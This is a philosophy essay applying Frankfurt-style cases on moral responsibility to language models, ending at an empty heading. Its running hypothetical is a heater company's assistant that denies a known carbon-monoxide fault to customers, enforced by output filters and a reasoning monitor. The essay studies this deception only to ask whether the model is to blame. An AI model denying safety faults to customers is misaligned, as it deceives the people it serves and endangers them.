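Neil Levy questions whether an intervener who never acts leaves a person's abilities unchanged. Cova quotes his example of Jillian, who sees a child drowning. She swims well, but her phobia of deep water is stronger than she realises and would overwhelm her if she tried to reach the child. Without her knowledge, a neurosurgeon has implanted a chip that will dampen the fear if she decides to go in. She does nothing, and the child drowns. Because of the chip, she could have saved the child and seems responsible for the death, whereas without it we could blame her only for not trying.

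The chip gave Jillian an ability without ever doing anything, so Levy asks how we can be sure that Black's device does not take an ability away from Jones. *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* argues that if we count helpful interveners like the neurosurgeon when we judge what someone can do, we have no principled reason to ignore Black. *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases* uses cases with the same structure against Vihvelin, who thinks that Jones keeps his ability to do otherwise.

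Levy's claim is easy to accept for AI systems, since a tool can extend what a system is able to do even when unused. Suppose the record of the fault was not in the prompt, but the assistant could have found it with one search and never searched. It makes sense to say the assistant should have looked only because it had the search tool. Similarly, a replacement filter that never acts still leaves the assistant unable to inform the customer.

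But idle devices may not affect every kind of ability. Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, distinguish abilities that responsibility always requires, such as responding to reasons, from those it requires only in particular circumstances, such as being able to rescue this child. Suppose Jillian has her phobia but no chip, ignores the child, and then robs an old lady further along the beach. Her phobia does not excuse the robbery. So even without the chip she has whatever responsibility always requires, and the chip could not have given it to her.

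Cova and Naar explain the difference by distinguishing general from specific abilities. In Whittle's example, a swimmer tied to his chair has the general ability to swim but not the specific ability to swim now. An idle device can easily change specific abilities, because they depend on what would happen in the agent's actual situation. Responding to reasons is a general ability, so we should expect the agent to keep it when Black is present.

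This difference appears when we put the assistant behind the replacement filter and repeat the three prompts that tested its response to reasons. The customer gets a denial every time, even when, according to the records, the fault can leak carbon monoxide. The model's draft still changes to "Yes" for the gas leak, as it did without the filter, but someone who saw only the replies would conclude that the assistant ignores reasons. The filter makes the whole service unresponsive to reasons without changing the model. Levy's argument is therefore strongest for someone who counts the filter as part of the agent.

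Cova's own reply to Levy is that we can judge Jones directly, without comparing him to a Jones who acts without Black present. Frankfurt made that comparison and assumed that Black's presence made no difference, which is the assumption Levy attacks. In Cova's survey, 94 per cent of those who said they had made the comparison held Jones responsible, as did 89 per cent of those who said they had not. The difference was not statistically significant, and 156 of the 179 participants said the question was easy.

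According to Cova and Naar, Levy replied in 2014 that direct judgements might also rest on a hidden assumption, that a person's capacities lie entirely inside them. The survey cannot rule this out, since people can rely on an assumption without noticing it. The distinction between general and specific abilities is a better answer, because it applies to fragile glasses as well as to minds, so it probably doesn't come from a prejudice about minds.

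### Filters that make mistakes

A Frankfurt case requires that Black cannot fail, because if he might, Jones could have done otherwise. Real filters do fail, letting some forbidden text through and blocking some that they should allow. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts the rule forbids. No such algorithm exists for some rules, including idealised ones that judge a text by whether it is true. Every filter for such a rule misclassifies infinitely many texts. The proof does not show how common errors are in practice, so a filter may still be accurate in ordinary use.

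A rule about exact wording is much easier to enforce than a rule about meaning, such as "Never admit the fault", because admissions can take many forms. The operator could instead replace every reply that is not identical to its approved denial. A program can do that perfectly by comparing the two texts, so this filter would be as reliable as Black. But it would also replace every harmless reply, including a question about which heater the customer owns. To avoid that, the operator would have to turn the filter on only when someone asks about faults, and the program that recognises such questions could make mistakes.

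A filter that blocks too much can intervene without anyone noticing. Suppose it bans the phrase "known fault". The model writes "No, this heater has no known faults", the filter blocks the sentence, and the software replaces it with the company's denial, which is word for word the same. The model wrote a denial unaided, but the company's denial is the one that misled the customer. This is not a Frankfurt case, because the filter intervened, but you could tell that only from the logs.

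Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of admissions. With sampling at temperature 1, about 24 customers in 10,000 would still learn the truth, if we count every reply beginning with "Yes" as an admission. Strictly speaking, the customer's false belief was then avoidable. But what matters is whether the filter would have caught the particular admissions this model might have written in answer to this question, rather than its average error rate. An engineer can test this by sampling several thousand replies and running the filter on each admission.

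If the filter missed a few of the outputs it was meant to block, a defender of the principle could say that the model had an alternative. That alternative would still fall short of McKenna's standard, because the model had no control over whether the filter made a mistake. The model would be to blame for the customer's false belief only because the filter had a flaw that the model didn't know about.

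## Whether Frankfurt cases settle anything about a deterministic model

To refute the principle of alternate possibilities, Frankfurt needs an agent who is clearly responsible for an act and clearly could not have avoided it. Widerker, Kane and Ginet each argue that no example can meet both conditions, because whatever removes the alternative also puts the agent's responsibility in doubt. Their argument starts from the prior sign, the twitch that Black uses to predict what Jones is about to decide.

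### The dilemma about the prior sign

Jones twitches, Black sees the twitch and does nothing, and Jones decides as Black hoped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection to this case as a dilemma about whether the twitch, or something accompanying it, determined the decision.

If the twitch determined Jones's decision, insisting that he is responsible begs the question against the incompatibilist, who disputes that anyone can be responsible for a determined decision. If the twitch did not determine the decision, Jones could have twitched and then decided the other way. Black would not have stopped him, because the twitch was his only evidence of what Jones would decide. Jones therefore had a real alternative, and the example does not refute the principle that responsibility requires alternate possibilities.

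The dilemma concerns what happens between the twitch and the decision, so Frankfurt does not resolve it by saying in a footnote that the twitch need not follow inevitably from anything earlier.

Kane's version of the objection does not depend on a prior sign such as a twitch. Cain (2014), in *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples*, quotes him as arguing that if nothing settles Jones's choice before he makes it, Black cannot know it beforehand. Black can either wait to see what Jones chooses, when it is too late to intervene, or act earlier, which makes Black rather than Jones responsible for the result.

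Cain disputes this with a counterexample. An atom wanders at random but never jumps, and a controller wants it to be at a certain point at noon. He plans to seize it if it is ever more than a tenth of a metre away with less than a tenth of a second to go, or more than a hundredth of a metre away with less than a hundredth of a second to go, and so on without end. If the atom always stays within these limits, it must be at the point at noon, because it cannot jump. Yet at every moment before noon it could still have gone somewhere else. So the controller can guarantee the result without interfering, even though the result was not settled at any earlier moment.

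This is ingenious, and it may well refute Kane's argument as he stated it. But it doesn't work for a language model, because it needs a process that approaches its result through infinitely many moments, and a model writes a finite number of tokens. Just before the last draw, the answer is either settled or open.

### Predicting an answer by running a copy

Suppose the heater company installs a program to play Black's role. The program predicts the assistant's answer and, if it predicts an admission, takes over before the first token. The replacement filter, by contrast, works on finished text.

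Under greedy decoding, once the model has computed its scores, 2.0 for "No" and 1.0 for "Yes", the higher score is a prior sign that never fails. But the sign is reliable because the scores and the decoding rule determine the token. Anyone who thinks determinism excuses an agent will say that the assistant was already excused before the company installed the predictor.

With sampling at temperature 1, the same scores are an unreliable sign of what the assistant will reply. If the predictor does nothing whenever "No" has the higher score, about 24 replies in 100 will still begin with "Yes". It could do better by first running a copy of the assistant, which will write exactly the same reply given the same seed and fixed arithmetic. But this works only because the weights, the prompt and the seed together determine the reply, so the incompatibilist's objection to determined answers applies again.

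The company might instead take its random numbers from a physical source, such as electrical noise, so that there is no seed to reuse. The copy's draws would then be independent of the original's. The two would begin with the same token only about 51 per cent of the time, and even after the copy had said "No", the original would say "Yes" 24 times in 100.

If the company recorded some physical noise in advance and fed it to both, prediction would be perfect again, although nothing determined the noise before the recording. This is fairly close to Frankfurt's footnote, with the recording in the role of the twitch. It would not satisfy Kane, who requires the choice to be open when the agent makes it, because the recording would already have settled the choice.

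Predicting the assistant's answer by running a copy raises another problem if the copy counts as the same model. In that case, the company lets the assistant answer, reads the answer in private, and then decides whether to let it answer again. This is output filtering with an extra step, not really prediction. A copy that said "Yes" would have told the truth, but only in a draft that nobody outside the company saw.

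Fischer (1995), in *Libertarianism and Avoid Ability*, points out that Widerker's criticism depends on rejecting a view held by the sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina. Molina thought there were facts about what each person would freely choose in any situation, although nothing determines the choice. If Black knew those facts, he could predict Jones's choice even if nothing determined it. Perhaps God could know them, but an engineer has no way to find out what a noise source would have produced.

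### Mele and Robb's two processes

Frankfurt's defenders have mostly tried to repair the example by removing the sign that determines the decision. Mele and Robb (1998), in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases*, designed their case to be immune to Widerker's and Kane's objections. In it, Black's back-up process runs alongside the agent's own deliberation. The agent, Bob, decides on his own to steal a car, and nothing determines how his deliberation will come out. But the back-up process is deterministic and, as Ginet and Palmer (2010) describe it in *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case*, would have caused the same decision at the precise time Bob made it if he had not made it on his own.

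*Rescuing Mele/Robb-Style Cases* (Rychter 2023) discusses the main objection, which comes from Widerker and Carlos Moya. They ask what stops Black's deterministic process from causing Bob's decision, since it is already running and has reached the moment when it is set to do so. If it does cause the decision, Bob's decision was determined after all. Mele and Robb stipulate that Bob's brain gives precedence to his own deliberation, but the critics doubt that a brain could work like that.

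A program could ensure that the first token is "No" by sampling it as usual, keeping it if it is "No", and replacing it with "No" otherwise. The code specifies which process takes precedence. But whether the program replaces the token depends on what the sampler picked, and 24% of the time that is "Yes". This is the output filter again, applied to one token instead of a whole reply. The assistant had an alternative, if picking a token that the program immediately overwrites counts as one.

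Rychter proposes a variant in which both processes cause Bob's decision and each would have been enough alone. If Bob's deliberation had gone the other way, he would have made two contradictory decisions at once. Rychter argues that Black's contribution doesn't cancel Bob's responsibility, just as neither of two people who shoot a victim at the same moment is excused by the other's guilt. That seems right about the shooters. To build this variant into the assistant, the programmer would write a rule that outputs "No" if either the sampler or a fixed setting calls for it, and leave the setting permanently on. An engineer who read that code would probably say that the sampler no longer did anything.

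As Rychter admits, the variant also loses what made Frankfurt's example persuasive, because the thing that makes Bob's decision unavoidable now helps to cause it.

### Hunt's blocked pathways

Hunt's case, in which something has closed every neural pathway except the one Jones uses, resembles token removal. Pereboom objects by imagining an atom that falls in a straight line but could swerve at any point. If the atom were in a frictionless tube that fit it exactly, it would fall just as before but could no longer swerve, and Pereboom thinks it is at best unclear whether its path would still be undetermined.

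If a language model's software removes every token except "No" before the draw, softmax gives "No" a probability of 1, and the random number makes no difference. The company can quickly build Hunt's case this way, but the answer will be determined, as the critics predicted.

Moya adds that a person with blocked pathways does not respond to reasons, because Bob would have decided to steal the car even if he had learned that it had a device that kills nearly every thief. This objection damages the brain case more than the assistant case, because the blocked cells are part of what Bob deliberates with. The assistant's software removes "Yes" only after the model has scored it, so the model still responds to reasons, as it does behind a replacement filter.

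### Pereboom's tax evader

Pereboom's case also uses a sign, but one that does not occur in the actual course of events. Joe is considering claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a moral reason first struck him with a certain force, and even then he might claim it anyway. Nothing determines whether the reason will strike him that way. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would respond if it did by making Joe decide to cheat. The reason never strikes him, he decides to cheat, and the device stays idle.

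Joe could not have decided to be honest, because he would first have had to pass through a state that sets off the device. The absence of the reason at any particular moment did not determine his decision, since the reason could still have come to him in the next moment.

Ginet objects that if the reason had struck Joe slightly earlier, he would not have decided on his own to cheat when he did. So if we blame him for deciding at that precise moment, we blame him for something he could have avoided. In reply to other critics, Pereboom has since refined the example and revised his account of which alternatives are robust enough to matter.

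This case would be the most interesting of the three to build. In it, an assistant samples its reasoning before it answers, and it admits the fault only if the reasoning has mentioned the customer's safety. A monitor reads the reasoning as it appears and would switch to a canned denial if safety came up. Safety doesn't come up in this conversation, though it could have at many points, so the monitor does not intervene and the assistant denies the fault.

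"Never" has to hold without exception, because otherwise the assistant might make an admission that the monitor misses. Nucleus sampling could guarantee this. If "No" always has a probability above 90 per cent after reasoning that leaves out safety, a threshold of 0.9 removes every other token. But once the assistant has written the last token of its reasoning without mentioning safety, "No" is the only possible answer. An incompatibilist can then say that the reasoning was open but the denial was determined. A programmer can't stipulate, as Pereboom can for Joe, that a moral reason might arrive at any moment up to the decision.

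All three cases have a further problem when a language model takes the agent's place. They are aimed at an incompatibilist who already agrees that Jones, Bob or Joe would be responsible if there were no intervener and nothing determined the decision. Few incompatibilists would say that about a model that samples. Kane would say that the draw was not the model's doing, with or without a monitor. So even a perfect engineering version of Joe would not persuade him that the principle is false, because he would not accept that the assistant was responsible. The engineering version can support the conditional claim that if the assistant would have been to blame without the monitor, it is also to blame when the monitor is present but idle.

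### Fischer's deterministic case

Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, instead assumes determinism, without taking a view on whether determinism alone removes alternatives. Black wants Jones to vote for the Democrat and has put a chip in his brain to ensure that he does. Jones always raises his left eyebrow before choosing the Democrat and his right before choosing the Republican. He raises the left, so Black knows the vote will follow and doesn't intervene. If Jones had raised the right, the chip would have acted. Determinism and Black together leave Jones unable to choose the Republican. His only remaining alternative is an involuntary movement of the right eyebrow.

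Fischer then concludes only that if Jones is not responsible, it is not because he lacked alternatives. He hopes to avoid begging the question by not asking us to agree that Jones is responsible. Afterwards, he takes up the separate question of whether determinism undermines responsibility in some other way.

The greedily decoded assistant with a predictor monitoring its scores has this structure. "No" has the highest score, so the predictor doesn't intervene, and its presence is surely no excuse. But Fischer wants the stronger conclusion that the lack of alternatives is no excuse. Someone who accepts the consequence argument will say that greedy decoding had already removed the alternatives. On that view the predictor removed none, so its irrelevance doesn't show that lacking alternatives is no excuse.

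Rychter concedes less to the incompatibilist. Suppose your only reason for believing that somebody in your department owns a Nissan is that you believe Tom, who works there, owns one. You can't dismiss evidence that Tom doesn't own a Nissan by saying that somebody in the department does. Many incompatibilists' only reason for believing that determinism excuses is that they accept the principle of alternate possibilities, so they can't defend the principle by pointing out that Jones's decision was determined. This is a good reply to someone who excuses the heater assistant only because it could not have said "Yes", but it doesn't affect Courtenage, who excuses machines because of where their wants came from.

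Fischer admits that the debate has reached a kind of stalemate. The more thoroughly an example rules out alternatives, the closer it comes to assuming determinism, so no example will force a committed opponent to concede. He still thinks it is reasonable to extrapolate. If Jones is responsible when only the movement of an eyebrow could have gone differently, he would presumably be responsible if nothing could have.

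We can put numbers on the extrapolation by lowering the temperature. "Yes" has a 24 per cent chance at temperature 1, about 1 in 22,000 at 0.1, and none at zero. It would be odd if blaming the assistant were fitting at 0.1 but not at zero. An incompatibilist can agree, and conclude that blaming it is not fitting at any temperature.

### What removes the alternative and what produces the answer

*Responsibility and the Actual Sequence* (Fischer 2012) quotes an objection from Clarke that would hold even if Frankfurt were completely right about Jones. Clarke points out that what ensures the act in a Frankfurt case need have nothing to do with what brings it about, whereas under determinism the same processes that bring about our acts also prevent it from being up to us whether we do them. He says that no amount of reflection on Frankfurt cases can make this "an entirely comfortable thought".

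Fischer calls the factors that bring an act about A-factors and the factors that make it inevitable B-factors. With an idle replacement filter, the A-factors of the denial are the prompt, the scores and the way the software picks a token. The filter guarantees that the customer will read a denial, so it is a B-factor for that outcome but not an A-factor. With greedy decoding, the scores and the rule of picking the highest-scoring token are both A-factors and B-factors.

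*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* offers a way to test this. Frankfurt says that if a person's lack of alternatives is not why he acted, we could subtract whatever removed them without affecting what happened or why. Subtracting an idle filter leaves every token the same, but if we subtract greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 1, about a third of replies no longer begin with "No". The original denial is therefore explained mostly by the high score for "No", partly by the decoding rule, and not at all by the filter.

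Fischer would say that this gives determinism too much weight. In his view, calling a process deterministic describes a property of the explanation but adds nothing to it, since we can't tell from determinism alone how Jones will vote. Likewise, we can't tell from temperature zero whether the assistant will say "Yes" or "No". But Fischer expects a sceptic to answer that a chain of particular causes stopped Jones from voting for the *Republican*, and that those causes do explain his vote. He is willing to grant this, and retreats to the claim that a factor which removes alternatives matters only if it also brings in something that undermines responsibility. The two sides disagree about whether determination itself undermines responsibility, so by this stage the Frankfurt case adds very little to the argument.

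Fischer also asks why losing alternatives through determinism should excuse an agent if lacking alternatives does not excuse in itself. Some ways of losing them do matter. Kurt and Jones both end up without an alternative, and we excuse Kurt because of how the bully removed his. It is harder to show that greedy decoding is like the bully. The bully makes Kurt do something he would not otherwise have wanted to do, whereas greedy decoding always takes the token that the model scored highest. Sampling would be a better candidate for overriding the model, because it takes a lower-scoring token a third of the time.

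### "Because" and "only because"

If we replace the principle of alternate possibilities, what follows also depends on the difference between the filter and the decoding rule. Frankfurt rejected a version that excuses people who acted because they could not have done otherwise, and adopted one that excuses people who acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

The "because" version avoids the counterexample involving Black but does almost nothing to weaken incompatibilism, as Frankfurt points out. If causes determined someone's action, he acted because of those causes. If being determined also means being unable to do otherwise, as incompatibilists think, then he acted because he could not have done otherwise, and the principle excuses him.

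Frankfurt rejects this version because when we accept "I did it because I had to" as an excuse, we take the speaker to mean that he did it only because he had to.

| Version of the fault question | Did whatever closed off the truth help produce the denial? | Excuse under "because"? | Excuse under "only because"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement filter that plays no part | No | No | No |
| Assistant learns of the filter and gives up on telling the truth | Yes | Yes | Only if it had no other motive for denying the fault |
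| Greedy decoding, no filter | Yes | Yes, if determinism removes alternatives | Only if no aim of its own led to the denial |
| Greedy decoding with an idle filter | The decoding did, the filter did not | As in the row above | As in the row above |

The last row matters to anyone defending the assistant, because a company may well use both a filter and deterministic decoding. A filter that doesn't intervene adds nothing to any excuse the decoding provides.

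Under "only because", whether the greedily decoded assistant is excused depends on whether an aim led to the denial, not just on whether the assistant had that aim. Frankfurt says that someone who acted only because he had to is excused even if he really wanted to do it, so wanting to act removes the excuse only if it contributed to the act. An engineer could test whether an aim contributed by keeping the decoding greedy and changing the aim, for instance by replacing an instruction to maximise sales with one to put customers' safety first. If the denial disappeared, the aim was part of the explanation. Whether an operator's instruction can become an aim *of the assistant's own* is a further question, and Keshet would say that it can't.

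An incompatibilist could reasonably object that Frankfurt treats wanting to do something and having to do it as two separate reasons, as they are when someone is threatened. Under greedy decoding, the aim affects the scores, and the scores both produce "No" and exclude "Yes". So "it denied the fault because it wanted the sale" and "it denied the fault because it could say nothing else" may describe the same chain of causes. It isn't clear that mentioning the want shows that anything besides the necessity caused the denial.

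Frankfurt's principle also gives only a condition under which someone is excused. It doesn't imply that everyone else is responsible, so an assistant that doesn't qualify for this excuse may still have another one. Frankfurt claims only that the principle does not appear to conflict with the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism.

### An argument that doesn't need the principle

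An idle filter is therefore no excuse for the assistant's denial, whatever the temperature. Whether determinism is an excuse needs an argument that Frankfurt's example neither contains nor rules out. One candidate is van Inwagen's Direct Argument, so called because it does not go through the principle of alternate possibilities. Adapted from the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it runs:

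1. Under greedy decoding, the denial is an inevitable consequence of the weights, the prompt and the decoding rule, and the assistant is not responsible for any of these.
2. If someone is not responsible for one thing, and another is its inevitable consequence, they are not responsible for the other thing either.
3. So the assistant is not responsible for the denial.

Someone who thinks that the assistant helped to shape its own weights during training will question the first premise. The case of Jones and Black is a problem for the second. Jones is not responsible for Black's presence, which makes his decision inevitable, yet he seems responsible for the decision. An incompatibilist can respond by restricting the premise to cases in which the factors that made the consequence inevitable also brought it about. The restricted premise still applies to the greedily decoded assistant but no longer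 to Jones. But a compatibilist who thinks that some determined agents are responsible has no reason to accept it, and the verdict on Jones doesn't support it, because the restriction was written to exclude his case.

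## Refusals, omissions, praise and blame

The heater assistant's denial is a bad act. Now suppose a user asks a language model how to get into an ex-partner's email account without her noticing. The model declines and says that reading her messages could put her in danger. An output filter checks this reply and lets it through. If the model had written the instructions, the filter would have replaced them with a refusal, so the user would have learned nothing either way.

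It is hard to say whether the model deserves credit for refusing. The refusal is a good act, and some philosophers think that praise for good acts doesn't require an alternative, although blame for bad ones does. But the refusal is also an omission, since the model didn't supply the instructions, and some philosophers think that responsibility for omissions requires an alternative even if responsibility for acts doesn't.

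### Praise without an alternative

In *Asymmetrical freedom*, Wolf (1980) argued that people who do the right thing for the right reasons are responsible for it even if they are determined to do it, while people who do wrong are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Her 1990 book, reviewed in Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (1992), describes a woman who sees a boy drowning and jumps in without deliberating. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have stood by. It would be perverse to praise her less for that. But if kleptomania or a terrible upbringing makes someone unable to act well, Wolf thinks we should not blame them.

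Wolf thinks the freedom that matters is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. The rescuer had that ability, because she used it, but we have to ask whether a thief had it, because he didn't. Wolf sees no value in a further power to act against all one's reasons, and language models illustrate her point. If the operator raised the temperature until the model gave out the instructions once in a thousand requests, nobody would think better of its 999 refusals.

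Dana Nelkin defends a similar position. *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility, by Dana K. Nelkin* (2014), a review of her book, describes it as the view that people are responsible when they act with the ability to recognise and act for good reasons. Nelkin supports it with the maxim that "ought" implies "can", which she takes to require that people could have done otherwise only when they did wrong.

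Frankfurt drew no such distinction. He thought that if Black never intervenes, his presence doesn't reduce the blame Jones deserves for a bad act or the praise he deserves for a good one. Fischer and Ravizza defend this with a pair of cases. Martha rescues a drowning child, and if she had considered not doing so, irresistible guilt would have made her do it. Joe pushes a child off a pier for his own reasons, and if he had wavered, a device that Max had put in his brain would have made him do it. Neither the guilt nor the device plays any part in what actually happens. If Martha deserves praise, Joe seems to deserve blame, although he had no alternative either. Fischer and Ravizza think Wolf went wrong by generalising from cases like kleptomania, where whatever excuses the agent also causes the act.

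Wolf could limit her claim to cases where whatever makes an act inevitable also helps cause it. That would exclude Joe and an idle filter, but not greedy decoding. The model could then deserve credit for a greedily decoded refusal but not blame for a greedily decoded lie. Fischer and Ravizza don't refute this narrower claim, but they doubt it offers much comfort, because it implies that nobody is to blame for anything if determinism is true and removes alternatives.

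Even if praise and blame have the same requirements, we may need better evidence to blame than to praise. Vilhauer (2015), in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, argues that treating someone as blameworthy requires stronger reasons to believe they had the necessary control. So we could reasonably praise a model on evidence too weak to justify blaming it. But this argument is about how to treat a model when we are unsure whether it is responsible, and doesn't settle whether it is.

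### Luther and the model that never complies

Suppose the developers train the model until no wording of the email request will make it give the instructions. A human comparison is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have told the emperor Charles V, "Here I stand. I can do no other". Frankfurt called this kind of inability volitional necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an addict's craving is in some sense alien to him, whereas Luther's compulsion came from values he had made his own. We may even admire Luther more because he could not recant.

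Dennett accepted that Luther could not have done otherwise. According to List, Dennett still counted the refusal as free because Luther was its author. On this reading, the model's refusal could also be free even though it was unable to comply, provided the refusal was its own. It would be more plausible to call the refusal its own if concern for the ex-partner also shaped its other answers, so that it declined to track her phone but helped the user recover his own files. If the model had merely learned to produce a stock sentence whenever "ex" and "password" appeared together, the refusal would hardly be its own.

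List himself thinks Luther was able to recant, but only by giving up what he believed in, which he refused to do. The model would have had a choice too if the best explanation of its refusal is that it considered helping and decided against it. But List faces the same difficulty here as with an assistant set on concealing faults: if the model's values are firm enough, there may be no state with those values in which it complies.

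The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid would have given Luther less credit. People said that the Roman statesman Cato was "good because he could not be otherwise". Reid replied that this, taken literally, "is not the praise of Cato, but of his constitution", which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. The objection applies even more strongly to a language model, because we know who made its constitution. But if it is sound, the model doesn't deserve blame either, so a company can't use the objection to take credit for its model's refusals and then blame the model for lying.

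Defenders of the principle usually trace Luther's responsibility back to earlier choices that formed his conscience. The encyclopedia adds that he must then have known, at least roughly, how those choices would shape him, which is a demanding condition even for people. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* defends a looser requirement, that the person was able to do otherwise on at least one occasion. The model may seem to meet this easily, since early in training it probably complied with some harmful requests and refused others, though a critic of sampling will say that those answers varied by chance and don't show an ability to do otherwise.

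### The bystander and the sharks

Most of the literature on omissions is about bad ones. Suppose a customer asks the heater assistant how to clean the burner. The assistant explains how but doesn't mention the known fault, although no instruction required it to leave that out. If it had included a warning, the filter would have deleted it.

This resembles Fischer and Ravizza's case of John, who can't be bothered to save a drowning child and doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him on the way. Almost everyone who has written about the case agrees that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for not trying. But the sharks, like Black, never intervened, so if Black's presence doesn't affect Jones's responsibility, it is puzzling that the sharks' presence should affect John's.

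In 1991, Fischer and Ravizza concluded that a person can be responsible for an act without having been free to refrain from it, but is responsible for an omission only if they were free to do what they omitted. Fischer's explanation was that a person can guide an act without having alternatives, but an omission involves nothing to guide, so the only control available is the freedom to do the omitted act. *Omissions Moral Luck and Minding the Epistemic Gap* still defends a version of this difference.

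Frankfurt replied in 1994 with a kind of case now known as Sloth. There are no sharks, but if John had seriously considered a rescue, something would have stopped him from forming the intention. He never considers it. He could not have saved the child, yet this time he seems responsible for the failure. Cyr's *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions* quotes Frankfurt's remark that the distinction between acts and omissions is "not a very deep one". Fischer and Ravizza later withdrew their claim.

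Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, distinguishes the two beach cases. If John had somehow come to intend a rescue, he could have carried it out in Sloth, where the water was safe, but not in the case with the sharks. Clarke therefore proposes that someone is responsible for not doing a thing only if they would have been able to do it had they intended to. He makes an exception for people who are responsible for the obstacle, such as a man who released the sharks the day before. The exception also covers the heater company, because it installed the filter.

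For the missing warning, Clarke's condition makes the verdict depend on the safeguard:

- **A filter that deletes finished warnings** is like the sharks. The assistant is not responsible for leaving the customer unwarned, though it may be responsible for not writing a warning.
- **A filter with an exception for danger to life** is like Clarke's case of a marine biologist who would have lured the sharks away if John had gone in. If the warning would have qualified, the assistant could have got it through and may be responsible for the customer's not getting it.
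- **A monitor that changes the model's internal activity** before it can form an intention to warn is like Sloth. The assistant may again be responsible for leaving the customer unwarned.

The last result is odd because the model is responsible for more under the most intrusive safeguard than under the simple filter. Clarke could reply that people judge John the same way.

He also discusses a good omission, which is closer to the email request. A thief decides not to rob a man whose Mercedes has a flat tyre. He doesn't know that five gangsters are watching the car and would have killed him if he had tried. Clarke, like Fischer and Ravizza, holds that the thief is not responsible for not robbing the man, though he might be responsible for not trying to. Similarly, the model could deserve credit for writing a refusal instead of instructions, but not for the user never receiving any. So the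 filter needn't cancel all the credit, even if responsibility for omissions requires alternatives.

### Do acts and omissions really differ?

Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, argues that nobody has found a good place to draw the line. He adds two cases to Sharks and Sloth. In Penned-in Sharks, an observer would have released the sharks from their pen if John had gone into the water. In Hero, John saves the child, but if he had seriously considered not doing so, the observer would have given him an irresistible urge to save her. Swenson sees no relevant difference between one case and the next. Since John is not responsible in Sharks, he is not responsible in Hero either. But Hero has the same structure as Frankfurt's original example, so we should doubt that Jones is responsible in that example.

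Cyr accepts every step and runs the argument backwards. John is responsible in Hero, so he is responsible in Sharks too.

| Case | Fischer and Ravizza (1998) | Clarke | Swenson | Cyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharks: already in the water | No | No | No | Yes |
| Penned-in Sharks: an observer would release them | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sloth: something would stop John from intending a rescue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
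| Hero: John saves the child and would have had to | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

(The entries show whether John can be responsible for the failure or, in Hero, for the rescue. Swenson's are where his argument leads.)

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish the first two rows by holding fixed that the observer does not open the pen. Clarke and Swenson object that the sharks' attack and the observer's intervention would both have been responses to John's entering the water, so there is no reason to hold one fixed and not the other. The software equivalents are a filter that is already running and one that an employee would have switched on, and it is hard to see why the model's responsibility should depend on which the company used.

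In Swenson's main objection to Clarke, Jones votes for candidate A, knowing that this means not voting for B. Black's chip would have taken over as soon as Jones formed the intention to vote for B. Frankfurt's followers hold Jones responsible for voting for A, but Clarke's condition implies that he is not responsible for not voting for B. Clarke expects some asymmetry because he suspects that an omission is merely the absence of an act, not a special kind of act, just as the absence of a lion is not a special kind of animal. Swenson answers that this doesn't explain why responsibility for absences should require a different kind of control.

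Sartorio's explanation, as Swenson reports it, is that an act can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, but an omission cannot. So if the sharks would have prevented the rescue, John's staying on the beach did not cause the child's death. Graham (2018) describes how she applies the same idea to a man who decides not to call the police, unaware that the phones are dead. His not calling has different causes than it would have had if the phones had worked, so she can still say that responsibility depends only on actual causes.

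If she is right, the same filter affects a lie and a silence differently. When the assistant denies the fault, its denial can cause the customer's false belief even though the filter would have produced that belief anyway. When the assistant doesn't mention the fault, its silence doesn't cause the customer's ignorance, because the filter would have kept the customer ignorant anyway. This fits the common feeling that lying is more of an intervention than keeping quiet.

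Swenson's counterexample is a version of Sloth in which the observer would have killed John with a bolt of lightning if he had considered a rescue. A dead man doesn't *omit* to save anyone, so the child would have drowned even without John's omission. Sartorio's principle then implies that John is not responsible, though he may be responsible in the ordinary version, where the observer would have made him omit the rescue. Similarly, the assistant would not be responsible if a monitor would have shut it down, but might be if the monitor would have steered it towards silence, and this difference seems arbitrary.

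Cyr's view avoids these distinctions, but it requires blaming John for a death that he could not have prevented. Cyr suggests that we excuse John because his case looks like ordinary cases in which someone can't act. A bank customer held at gunpoint can't press the alarm, and the gun is also why he doesn't. The sharks are not why John stays on the beach, so he could not decently offer them to the child's parents as an excuse. Cyr also cites Cova's finding that people's intuitions about the case are mixed. Swenson trusts his verdict on John more than his verdict on Jones, partly because the beach case is more realistic and partly because Widerker's question about what Jones should have done instead makes him less sure about Jones. *Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions* (2021) also rejects the asymmetry, with an argument meant to work on any account of what omissions are.

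Cyr has a stronger argument from determinism. Suppose determinism removes alternatives, and only responsibility for omissions requires them. Then people in a deterministic world could be responsible for their actions but never for their omissions, such as failing to feed a child. A greedily decoded assistant could likewise be blamed for any false sentence it wrote, but never for leaving out a warning. Anyone who thinks a deterministic model can be blamed for lying should find that hard to accept.

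Much of the disagreement about the filtered warning disappears once we say exactly what the assistant failed to do. If it samples its output, it could have *written* a warning, and the filter doesn't excuse it for not writing one. The filter, like the sharks, matters only to whether the assistant is also responsible for the fact that the customer wasn't warned.

### Whose refusal was it?

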